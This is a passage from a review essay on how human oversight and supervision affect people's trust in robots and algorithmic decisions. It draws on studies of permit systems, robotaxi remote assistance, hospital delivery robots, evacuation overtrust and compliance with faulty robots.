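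Horvath and colleagues also expected human involvement to make people more tolerant of a system's other faults, such as low accuracy, but found little evidence of this. People minded a £100 parking permit less, by 7 percentage points, when humans made 75% of the decision and officials had little discretion, but this was one of dozens of combinations tested. A hospital shouldn't expect people to tolerate a robot that often bumps into them just because a sign tells them about its supervisor.

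### A person who decides and a person who watches

Human involvement also had little effect on how fair people thought the permit systems were. It raised fairness ratings by at most 2 points, in the visa task, compared with 11 for greater accuracy. An experiment on illegal holiday rentals found a much larger effect when a person clearly made the final decision.

Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 223 people to read about a city that uses AI to investigate reports of illegal rentals. In one version, the AI decided alone and the city sent the owner a warning letter. In the other, a civil servant considered the AI's assessment and decided whether to send the letter. Participants rated the decision-maker's ability, benevolence and integrity, the three qualities that Mayer, Davis and Schoorman use to describe trustworthiness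 between people.

People rated the decision-maker higher on ability, integrity and benevolence when a civil servant decided. The difference between the two versions accounted for 32% of the variation in ratings of ability, 24% for integrity and 18% for benevolence. Average benevolence rose from −1.68 to −0.49 on a scale from −3 to +3, so people still didn't think the decision-maker was well-disposed towards owners, even when it included a human. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that a warning letter may have seemed harsh whoever sent it.

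People also rated the process about 1.25 points fairer on a seven-point scale when a civil servant decided. Yurrita and colleagues found that higher ratings of the decision-maker's ability could statistically explain this whole difference, and so could higher ratings of integrity. The two explanations overlap. Participants also gave all their ratings in the same session, so someone who thought the process was fair may have rated integrity higher for that reason.

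Earlier experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Yurrita's group found no significant difference in perceived fairness between full automation and a system with a human. The human in those experiments only supervised the algorithm, checking every decision in one experiment and only those where its confidence was low in the other. Yurrita and colleagues think people may see a human as more effective when the human makes the final decision. They also point out that they measured people's views differently, so the human's role may not be the only reason for the new result.

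If the human's role is the reason, robots are at a disadvantage. A delivery robot that had to wait for approval before passing each patient would make little progress, so its supervisor will often be on the loop, watching and able to stop it. The hospital could truthfully say that a person is watching the robot, but that may reassure people less than saying that a person makes its decisions.

Human review of a decision on paper also gives people a chance to argue their case, whereas the patient in the corridor can't argue with a remote supervisor in the two seconds before the robot arrives. Yurrita and colleagues first interviewed 21 people who rented out their homes, and one of them liked that a civil servant would let an owner "at least defend and argue".

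### What people may conclude from a human's presence

When a human is involved, people might expect someone competent to catch errors. In interviews by Yurrita and colleagues, 8 of 21 people said that civil servants could correct an AI's mistakes, which fits the large effect on ratings of ability in the later experiment.

Human involvement could also mean that someone will answer for the result. In the workshops reported in *Stakeholder Perspectives on Trustworthy AI for Parkinson Disease Management* (2025), participants said that human oversight added reassurance and accountability. Accountability may matter more for a benefits claim than for a robot in a corridor, because an official can reverse a bad decision but not an injury such as a broken hip. Naming a supervisor could still help an injured patient complain, and supervisors could be more careful if they know they may have to explain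 an accident.

People may also dislike being watched by a person. A patient in a hospital gown might prefer that only software, and not a supervisor, saw the robot's camera feed. The evidence on this is weak. Participants who believed that a person controlled Pepper were slightly less likely to show identification but slightly more likely to dance, and neither difference was close to significant. In the parking task, keeping personal data from other government departments raised support by 7 or 8 percentage points, more than any amount of human involvement did. But when Yurrita and colleagues replaced public records with doorbell or street cameras, people's ratings of the decision-maker's integrity did not fall significantly.

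Finally, a human's presence can reasonably suggest that the robot isn't good enough to work alone. Suppose 100 good hospital robots would fail on 1% of their trips if nobody stepped in, and 100 poor ones would fail on 10%. Hospitals give supervisors to 90 of the poor robots and 30 of the good ones. A patient who learns that a robot has a supervisor should conclude that it is probably poor, because 90 of the 120 supervised robots are.

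Without help, the supervised robots would fail on 7.75% of their trips on average, compared with 2.1% for the 80 robots without supervisors. The patient is safer near a supervised robot only if the supervisors prevent enough of its failures.

| Share of failures that supervisors prevent | Failures with a supervised robot | Failures with an unsupervised robot |
|---|---|---|
| One-quarter | 5.8% of trips | 2.1% of trips |
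| Three-quarters | 1.9% of trips | 2.1% of trips |
| Nine-tenths | 0.8% of trips | 2.1% of trips |

Robots with and without a supervisor are about equally safe when supervisors prevent 73% of failures. If supervisors prevent three-quarters of failures, the patient could reasonably consider the robot itself much less reliable and still feel slightly safer near it. If they prevent only a quarter, the patient should be worried to learn that the robot has a supervisor.

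The experiments may seem to disagree partly because they measured trust in different things. Fallahi and colleagues asked people to rate Pepper, so the skill of the person in the control room wouldn't necessarily raise its score. Yurrita and colleagues asked about a decision-maker that included the civil servant, and Horvath and colleagues asked people to choose between whole systems. Involving a human could raise people's trust in the person and machine together while lowering their trust in the machine or leaving it unchanged.

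Future experiments could test this by asking patients how many of the robot's next 100 trips would go wrong with its supervisor on duty, and how many would go wrong if it worked alone. If the sign lowered their estimate for the supervised robot and raised their estimate for the robot alone, patients would be trusting the supervisor to make up for a robot they considered weak.

### The remote staff behind robotaxis

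Robotaxi companies have had to explain how much help their cars get from people. A Waymo executive told the US Senate's commerce committee at a hearing in February 2026 that the company uses remote staff in the Philippines to help cars that get stuck. Seven robotaxi companies also sent Senator Ed Markey letters about their remote staff, according to a Futurism report drawing on earlier reporting by *Wired*.

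Waymo provides remote assistance. Its staff make higher-level decisions, such as where a stuck car should go next, and a spokesperson said they never take over the driving. Tesla also allows teleoperation. The company said in its letter that remote staff in Austin or Palo Alto may take direct control of a car as a last resort, in rare cases, at up to 10 miles per hour.

The difference matters to anyone in or near the car. With remote assistance, the car's software still drives, so it can brake for a pedestrian whom the remote person hasn't seen. In teleoperation, the remote person's view, their reaction time and any delay in the connection matter more. At 10 miles per hour, a half-second connection delay would add about 2.2 metres to the distance the car covers while the operator reacts.

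The number of remote staff also limits how closely a human can watch each car. Waymo has 70 remote assistants for 3,000 vehicles, and half of them are contractors in the Philippines, according to The News International's *Waymo and Tesla cars rely on remote human operators, not just AI*. A separate team in the United States deals with accidents and the police. Even if all 70 assistants worked at once, each would have about 43 vehicles. That could be enough if cars only occasionally need advice, but one person can't watch 43 cars continuously. A passenger who reads that people "monitor" the car might imagine much closer supervision.

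A true statement can also give passengers the wrong idea. In January 2026, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that its robotaxis in Austin were driving with "no safety monitor in the car". The news site Electrek reported that Tesla instead seemed to have people following the robotaxis in other cars. If so, Musk's statement was true, but people were still supervising the robotaxis.

Tesla refused to tell Markey how often its remote staff take control, because it considers this a trade secret. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, told *Wired* that companies have an incentive to hide such information because it would show how limited their cars are. She may be right about the incentive, but passengers could not judge a car by the number of interventions alone. A car programmed to request help in any unclear situation could need more interventions than one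 programmed to keep driving, and still be safer. Passengers would also need to know why the car needed help and what would have happened without it.

The hearing and the letters don't show whether passengers' trust has changed, and neither news report includes a survey of passengers. The number of rides wouldn't show this either, because it also depends on fares, waiting times and the number of cars. Some people may feel safer knowing that a person can help, while others may conclude that the cars can't really drive themselves.

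A company could test this by showing randomly chosen passengers different true descriptions of the same service before a ride. One group might read only that the car drives itself. A second might also read that the car can ask a remote person for advice, and a third might learn how many cars share each assistant and how often the cars ask for help. Passengers could then rate their trust in the car alone and in the whole service. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of mentioning a human, and comparing the second and third would show the effect of giving more detail about the oversight. Pedestrians would need a separate study because they share the road with the car but don't see messages in its app.

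### The assurance and the oversight behind it

The experiments on care plans, permits and holiday rentals all changed what people read, but none kept the description the same while changing how well a human caught errors. So they can show that an assurance raises trust, but not that the extra trust is justified.

Suppose the hospital's sign says that "a trained supervisor is watching this robot". On a busy night, the supervisor has twice as many robots to watch and three times as many trips go wrong. The sign stays the same, so the patient can't tell that night from an ordinary one.

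The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how badly a system can go wrong even when people oversee it. *AI under supervision*, from the Berlin research institute HIIG, describes how the tax authorities used an AI system to look for fraud. The system and its human oversight together produced discriminatory results, and the authorities wrongly asked more than 20,000 parents to repay money. The authorities could truthfully have told those parents that humans were involved, but that would not have protected them.

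*Putting a Human in the Loop* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2024) describes how adding a person to an automated decision system can make it less accurate even as people become more willing to use it. A measure of acceptance would then rise as the system got worse.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that many failures of human oversight come from technical design decisions that the supervisor can't control, and warns against using people as scapegoats. For example, if a robot's camera feed arrives three seconds late, even an attentive supervisor can't prevent a collision with something that appeared two seconds before impact. A sign that mentions only the supervisor could encourage the patient to wrongly blame them.

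Patients seem to want to know how oversight works, as well as that it exists. In focus groups for *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* (2025), patients wanted to know what oversight procedures were in place. They described oversight as involving regulators, care teams and even other patients, and said they would trust an AI tool more if their own care team reviewed its results. For the delivery robot, useful details would include how many robots each supervisor watches, whether the supervisor can stop them in time, and how often patients get hurt.

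The hospital could publish these details, but few patients would read them while a robot approached. A patient in the corridor can only decide where to stand, so they need something shorter and more practical. If the robot reliably stops for people by itself, a sign saying so would probably help more than one saying that somebody is watching. The hospital would have to test that the robot stops reliably before putting up the sign, and take the sign down if a sensor began to fail.

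## How far do these findings apply to robots that interact with people?

The patient in the corridor differs from most of the people in these experiments. Those who ran the milk plant or supervised the search robots had controls, some practice, and displays that showed how their machines were doing. The patient has none of these and faces a physical robot that could knock them over. Findings about supervisors may still help predict what patients will do, but several differences could make those findings misleading.

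### Supervisors, users and bystanders

Models of a supervisor's trust use a long record of successes and failures. A bystander may have only a few encounters with the robot, so their trust depends much more on what they believed beforehand. Under the invented rule that each success closes 5% of the gap between trust and its maximum of 1, two patients who start at 0.30 and 0.80 would reach only 0.49 and 0.85 after six uneventful meetings with the robot, and they may go home before meeting it again. Two supervisors with the same starting points would see enough trips for the difference to fade. The robot's performance seems to affect supervisors' trust more than their general attitudes do, but the reverse could be true of patients.

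Krüger and Prilla observe that few models of trust consider people and robots who physically work together (cited in Kalluri, 2026, *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*).

People can also differ in how much they trust the same robot, which is a problem for a robot that adapts to its supervisor's trust. One of the planners described earlier would send the robot through the kitchen once its supervisor trusted it enough, but the cooks carrying hot pans there might trust it much less. If the supervisor's trust is 0.9 and a cook's is 0.3, the average of 0.6 is wrong for both. Kalluri mentions a model by Guo and colleagues for teams of several people and several robots, which includes both direct and indirect experience. This could help describe the trust of a patient who has never interacted with the robot but has watched the nurses walk past it calmly.

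### What a distant supervisor can prevent

Suppose the robot travels at 1 metre per second and its remote supervisor sees a patient step out of a doorway. If she takes 1.5 seconds to react and the connection adds 0.3 seconds, the robot covers 1.8 metres before it starts braking. If it then slows by 1 metre per second every second, it travels another 0.5 metres before stopping. A patient who keeps walking towards it at half a metre per second covers 1.4 metres in those 2.8 seconds. The supervisor can therefore prevent a collision only if the two are at least 3.7 metres apart when the patient appears. If software on the robot started braking after 0.1 seconds, about 1.2 metres would be enough.

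The supervisor also has to be looking at the right camera feed. If she watches six feeds in turn for 5 seconds each, up to 25 seconds can pass before she returns to the right one. A slower robot would give her more time, but it would have to travel at less than 0.3 metres per second for a remote stop to begin within half a metre, even if she never looked away from its feed.

How much the supervisor's presence should reassure someone depends on which failures they fear. Suppose that 8 of the robot's next 10 failures develop slowly, as when it waits at a broken lift, and 2 are sudden, as when it doesn't brake for a person. If the supervisor catches 90% of the slow failures and none of the sudden ones, she prevents 72% of all failures. The nurse, who mainly wants her samples to arrive, can reasonably rely on the supervisor. The patient gets no protection from the sudden failures, even though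 the hospital could truthfully say that its supervisors prevent most failures.

A distant supervisor can still protect patients in slower ways, such as lowering the robot's speed at visiting time, noticing a failing sensor, or taking the robot off the ward after a near miss. Her supervision is a reason to trust the hospital to deal with an unsafe robot, but it gives little assurance that the robot will stop in the next two seconds.

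### Trust in a robot's intentions and manner

As Rezaei Khavas points out, research on automation treats machines as having no motives, so people worry only about how able and reliable the machines are. Operators in the milk plant, for example, had no reason to wonder whether the pump was deceiving them. Someone who lives with a robot may have other worries. *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes trust that a robot won't injure anyone, trust that it will do its job, and trust in its intentions or those of its makers. A robot that secretly sent a person's health information to their doctor could betray the third kind of trust even if it never made a mistake.

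Remote help could affect these kinds of trust in opposite ways. If a home robot calls a remote operator whenever it gets stuck, it may work more reliably, but it also lets a stranger see inside the home. The two effects might cancel out, leaving a single trust score unchanged.

Errors can also have different effects in a social robot. Salem and colleagues cite earlier work in which people found a humanoid robot more humanlike and likeable when it sometimes made inappropriate gestures, even though these made it less predictable. People would not necessarily have relied on it more, so a researcher who measured only liking could mistake a fault for an improvement.

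### A social robot that nobody was controlling

*Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (Heron and Lau, 2026), a small pilot study, reports that a robot's manner can affect trust even when no person controls the robot. In November and December 2025, 29 people at Laurentian University in Canada each played a detective game with Misty II, a social robot. The researcher left the room, and software ran the whole conversation.

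In the first task, participants had five minutes to find a culprit among 24 suspects by asking yes-or-no questions that only the robot could answer. In the second, they had ten minutes to locate a missing robot using technical logs. Misty could suggest ways to read the logs but didn't have the answer.

Misty followed one of two interaction policies. Under the neutral policy, it gave basic guidance, answered questions and briefly checked in after long silences. Under the responsive policy, it also offered encouragement and help when its software inferred that the person was frustrated or stuck.

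The main analysis excludes five sessions in which speech recognition failed in more than 60% of exchanges. The table shows the results for the other 24 people, with trust on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Neutral (10 people) | Responsive (14 people) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in Industrial Human-Robot Collaboration scale | 39 | 67 | 0.004 |
| Trust Perception Scale-HRI | 59 | 77 | 0.022 |
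| Overall accuracy in the tasks | 60% | 66% | 0.47 |
| People who found the right suspect | 30% | 64% | 0.10 |
| Exchanges with helpful guidance from the robot | 68% | 84% | below 0.001 |
| Exchanges in which communication broke down | 25% | 22% | 0.70 |

Heron and Lau conclude that people's trust depended more on the quality and tone of the interaction than on success at the tasks. But the responsive robot also gave more helpful guidance, and people who worked with it found the suspect about twice as often, though the groups were too small to be sure of that difference. Some of the extra trust may have come from better help rather than a warmer manner.

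They also found that people trusted the robot more when it expressed more empathy, with correlations of 0.53 and 0.65 for the two scales. These correlations add little to the comparison between policies, because the neutral robot never expressed empathy. Anything that made people trust the responsive robot more, including its better guidance, would produce a correlation with empathy across the two groups.

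When Heron and Lau put the five failed sessions back into their statistical model, the estimated advantage of the responsive policy roughly halved, from 15 to 7 points on the first scale and from 13 to 7 on the second. The range of plausible values then included zero on both scales. The larger estimates apply when the robot can understand the person it is talking to. A hospital that bought the robot should probably expect results closer to the smaller estimates, because the hospital would also have to serve patients whose speech the software couldn't follow.

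Heron and Lau acknowledge that leaving out the failed sessions may also have biased the comparison, because a robot's manner could affect whether communication fails. When people missed their appointments, the researchers gave the places to others without randomizing again, so the assignment to groups was not fully random.

### What a hidden operator leaves out

In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a hidden person controls a robot that participants believe to be autonomous. The Pepper experiment used this method for the group who thought the robot was acting alone. A hidden operator keeps the robot's behavior consistent, so researchers can change one thing at a time.

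The operator can also correct errors that an autonomous robot would make. Misty, for example, could answer a question about "orange hair" wrongly because its records used the term "red hair". A person would have understood the question. A hidden operator could probably have saved the five failed sessions, as well as many of the exchanges that broke down in the other 24.

A trust rating from a Wizard-of-Oz study describes a robot and a skilled person working together, even though participants don't know about the person. A hospital that used such a rating to predict trust in the robot alone would make the same mistake as a nurse who judges what the robot can do alone by how well it works with its supervisor.

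Researchers can partly fix this by telling the operator to make mistakes. A staged wrong turn shows how people react to a real one, since they don't know the operator caused it. But the researchers choose which errors occur and when. An autonomous robot may mishear someone five times in a row, leaving the person unsure whether to repeat the question, rephrase it or wait. Wizard-of-Oz studies are therefore better evidence of how people respond to a particular event than of how much they will trust a robot after a week of its ordinary errors.

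### Screens, volunteers and low stakes

Many studies of trust use pictures, videos or simulated robots. Rezaei Khavas reports that people are more willing to trust a robot, and even to obey its irrational commands, when it is physically present than when they see it on a screen. But physical presence had only a weak effect in two experiments in *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, in which a coach urged people to continue with a visual search task after they had asked to stop. People complied with a robot coach for up to 11 minutes, though less than with a human one. Those robots only had to talk, and presence may matter more when a robot moves around people and could hit them.

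Volunteers are often younger and healthier than hospital patients, and most meet the robot only once. Participants in Fallahi and colleagues' Pepper experiment were aged 19 to 40. In the Misty study, some volunteers passed the language screening but still had difficulty talking with the researcher before they met the robot. A patient who is hard of hearing or recovering from a stroke might find it even harder to talk to a robot.

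Low stakes are hard to avoid because, as Salem and colleagues note, an ethics board is unlikely to approve an experiment that puts people in real danger. Even if a robot did pose a risk, participants might assume that a university wouldn't let it hurt them. This may be less of a problem for predicting how patients will behave, since many patients probably assume the same of hospitals.

### Following a robot during a fire alarm

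Paul Robinette and colleagues tried to create a more realistic sense of danger. According to the Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), they recruited 42 volunteers, most of them students, to follow a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. For several others, it stopped and an experimenter said it had broken down.

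Once the volunteers were in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When people opened the door, the robot pointed them to an exit at the back of the building. They could instead have left the way they came in, through a doorway marked with exit signs.

The institute reports that everyone followed the robot, no matter how badly it had performed earlier. This surprised the researchers, because people in their earlier simulations had not trusted a robot that made mistakes. In further trials, people questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself. Even then, some followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

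The main result of *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* doesn't clearly show overtrust. The back exit was real, and it may have looked safer than the smoky hallway through which people had entered. A robot that can't find a conference room might still be able to locate the exits. *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot* (Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues, 2022) reports that only a third of the participants noticed the doorway they had used to come in. The others may have followed the robot because they saw no alternative. The people who headed for the dark, blocked room are better evidence of overtrust.

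*The Development of Overtrust* suggests that danger may make people trust a faulty robot more, perhaps because they want to hand over responsibility. If so, low-stakes experiments would underestimate overtrust in emergencies. But Robinette's earlier simulations also lacked a physical robot, so comparing them with the mock fire can't show whether danger increased people's trust.

A later experiment produced a similar result. In *characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), researchers set off a smoke alarm without warning, and a robot offered to lead people to a distant, less familiar exit. The researchers ran 112 people, alone or in groups, and report that 95.28% followed the robot. (That percentage fits 101 people out of 106, so they may have left six out.)

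Other evacuation research found much less compliance. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) cites another group's simulated evacuation in which only about 12% of people followed the robot. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, 2023) describes simulation experiments in which people often followed the crowd despite the robot's suggestions. People may be much more likely to follow a robot when they have nobody else to follow. Wagner, who also worked on the 2016 experiment, argues that researchers can't assume laboratory results will hold in a real emergency, and wants tests with real robots under realistic conditions.

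A robot that doesn't guide anyone can avoid some of this uncertainty. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) cites overtrust as one reason for robots to keep out of people's way during an evacuation instead of directing them. For the hospital's delivery robot, that would mean moving to the side of the corridor when the alarm sounds, which is safer whether or not patients trust it.

### Obeying a faulty robot at home

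People can also say they trust a robot less and still do what it asks. For *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (2015), Salem and colleagues invited 40 people, aged 19 to 60, to the same research house that Fallahi's group later used. Participants imagined they were visiting a friend for lunch, but only the friend's robot was there. The robot worked properly for some participants, but for the others it carried out their instructions incorrectly and sometimes moved in the wrong direction.

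The robot then asked people to do four odd things: throw away unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, pick up the friend's laptop to look for a recipe, and log in with a password it gave them. People rated the faulty robot significantly less trustworthy, but how often they complied did not differ significantly.

The University of Hertfordshire's *With robot helpers entering our homes in the not-too-distant future* gives the overall rate of compliance as 89.4%, which fits 143 of the 160 requests. Washburn and colleagues report that 27 of the 40 participants poured the juice into the plant. If both figures are right, people agreed to about 97% of the other requests, and the juice accounted for 13 of the 17 refusals. So people gave at least some thought to what they were asked to do. Salem and colleagues found that compliance depended on whether an action could be undone, and letters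 thrown in a bin are easier to recover than juice poured into a plant.

The experiment could also have missed a moderate effect of the robot's faults. With about 20 people in each group, it had a good chance of detecting a difference in the share of people who poured the juice only if that difference was at least about 40 percentage points.

When participants explained their decisions, 26 of the 40 gave answers that Salem and colleagues classed as "autopilot", meaning they had followed instructions. Eight mentioned the experiment or said they wouldn't normally behave this way, and six expressed regret. Some thought of the robot as an extension of the researcher or believed someone was controlling it remotely. They may have trusted the university to stop them from doing real damage, in which case the robot's faults would have mattered little.

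*A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction* links compliance closely to trust, but the link is weaker in an experiment like this one because volunteers may comply to avoid spoiling the study. A patient who meets a robot in a corridor wouldn't have that reason to comply, but even if they distrust the robot, they might step aside because it is heavier than they are.

### When people don't do what the robot wants

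Washburn and colleagues questioned whether people obey robots as readily as these experiments suggest. They asked students in a university library to follow a remotely controlled robot and deliver packages where it stopped. At one stop, the robot beeped in front of an emergency exit, but nobody opened the door, even when the robot waited for a minute. One participant explained that "an Amazon delivery driver wouldn't open someone's door".

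Washburn and colleagues conclude that the students didn't overtrust the robot. But it never asked them to open the door, and some students weren't sure what they were supposed to do. This had been much clearer with the robots in the evacuation and the research house. In the library, 9 of 11 people on their own left an unlabelled package on the floor outside a private common room. When the packages had labels, 3 of 4 went in. The samples are small, but the difference suggests that people hesitated partly because they didn't understand the task.

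The robot's faults had a clearer effect when people could see them happen. All three people who watched the robot bump into the emergency exit thought it was malfunctioning. This fits the evacuation trials, in which people questioned the robot after obvious errors during the emergency but not after earlier ones.

People who are going about their own business may also be less willing to help. Harvard SEAS's *automaton we trust* describes a robot that asked students to let it into a Harvard residence. Individuals let it in 19% of the time, and groups 71% of the time. When the robot asked to be let out instead, individuals agreed 40% of the time, but the difference from 19% wasn't statistically significant.

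The 19% is far below the 89.4% in the research house, perhaps because the students hadn't come to take part in an experiment. The request was also different, since letting a robot into a residence could put other people at risk. According to Washburn and colleagues, individuals were as likely as groups to let the robot in when it carried a box of cookies. Many who let it in said in interviews that they had recognized it as a security risk. Like the participants in the research house, they had doubts about the robot but did what it asked anyway.

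### Months and years with the same robot

A single session can't show what happens when a robot becomes part of ordinary life. Some of Salem's participants said they were so absorbed by the novelty that they would have done anything the robot asked. With more time, they might have become more critical as the novelty wore off, or stopped thinking about the robot's requests altogether, as supervisors can become complacent about a machine that usually works.

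Salem and colleagues ask what would happen if a robot worked correctly for two years and then made one serious mistake. The person living with it would have had little chance to foresee the mistake. If serious mistakes happen at random, two years without one is still consistent with a rate of up to about 1.5 a year (the upper 95% confidence limit), so even someone who watched the robot closely every day could not know whether it was safe enough.

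The company that makes the robot could know much more. If it had 5,000 robots in people's homes and they made 10 serious mistakes in a year, the average robot would make one about every 500 years. The company would have to look for mistakes that nobody reported, and one person's robot could have a fault that doesn't show up in the average. Salem and colleagues point out that cars have regular safety tests, while household robots had no such requirement in 2015. Wagner thinks evacuation robots will need tests every year.

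A remote operator would make long-term trust in a home robot harder to interpret, because the resident might not know how many of the robot's mistakes the operator fixes. Researchers would have to record these corrections, and also when the resident turns the camera off or sends the robot out of the room. The resident might do either because they don't want the operator watching, even if they trust the robot to do its job.
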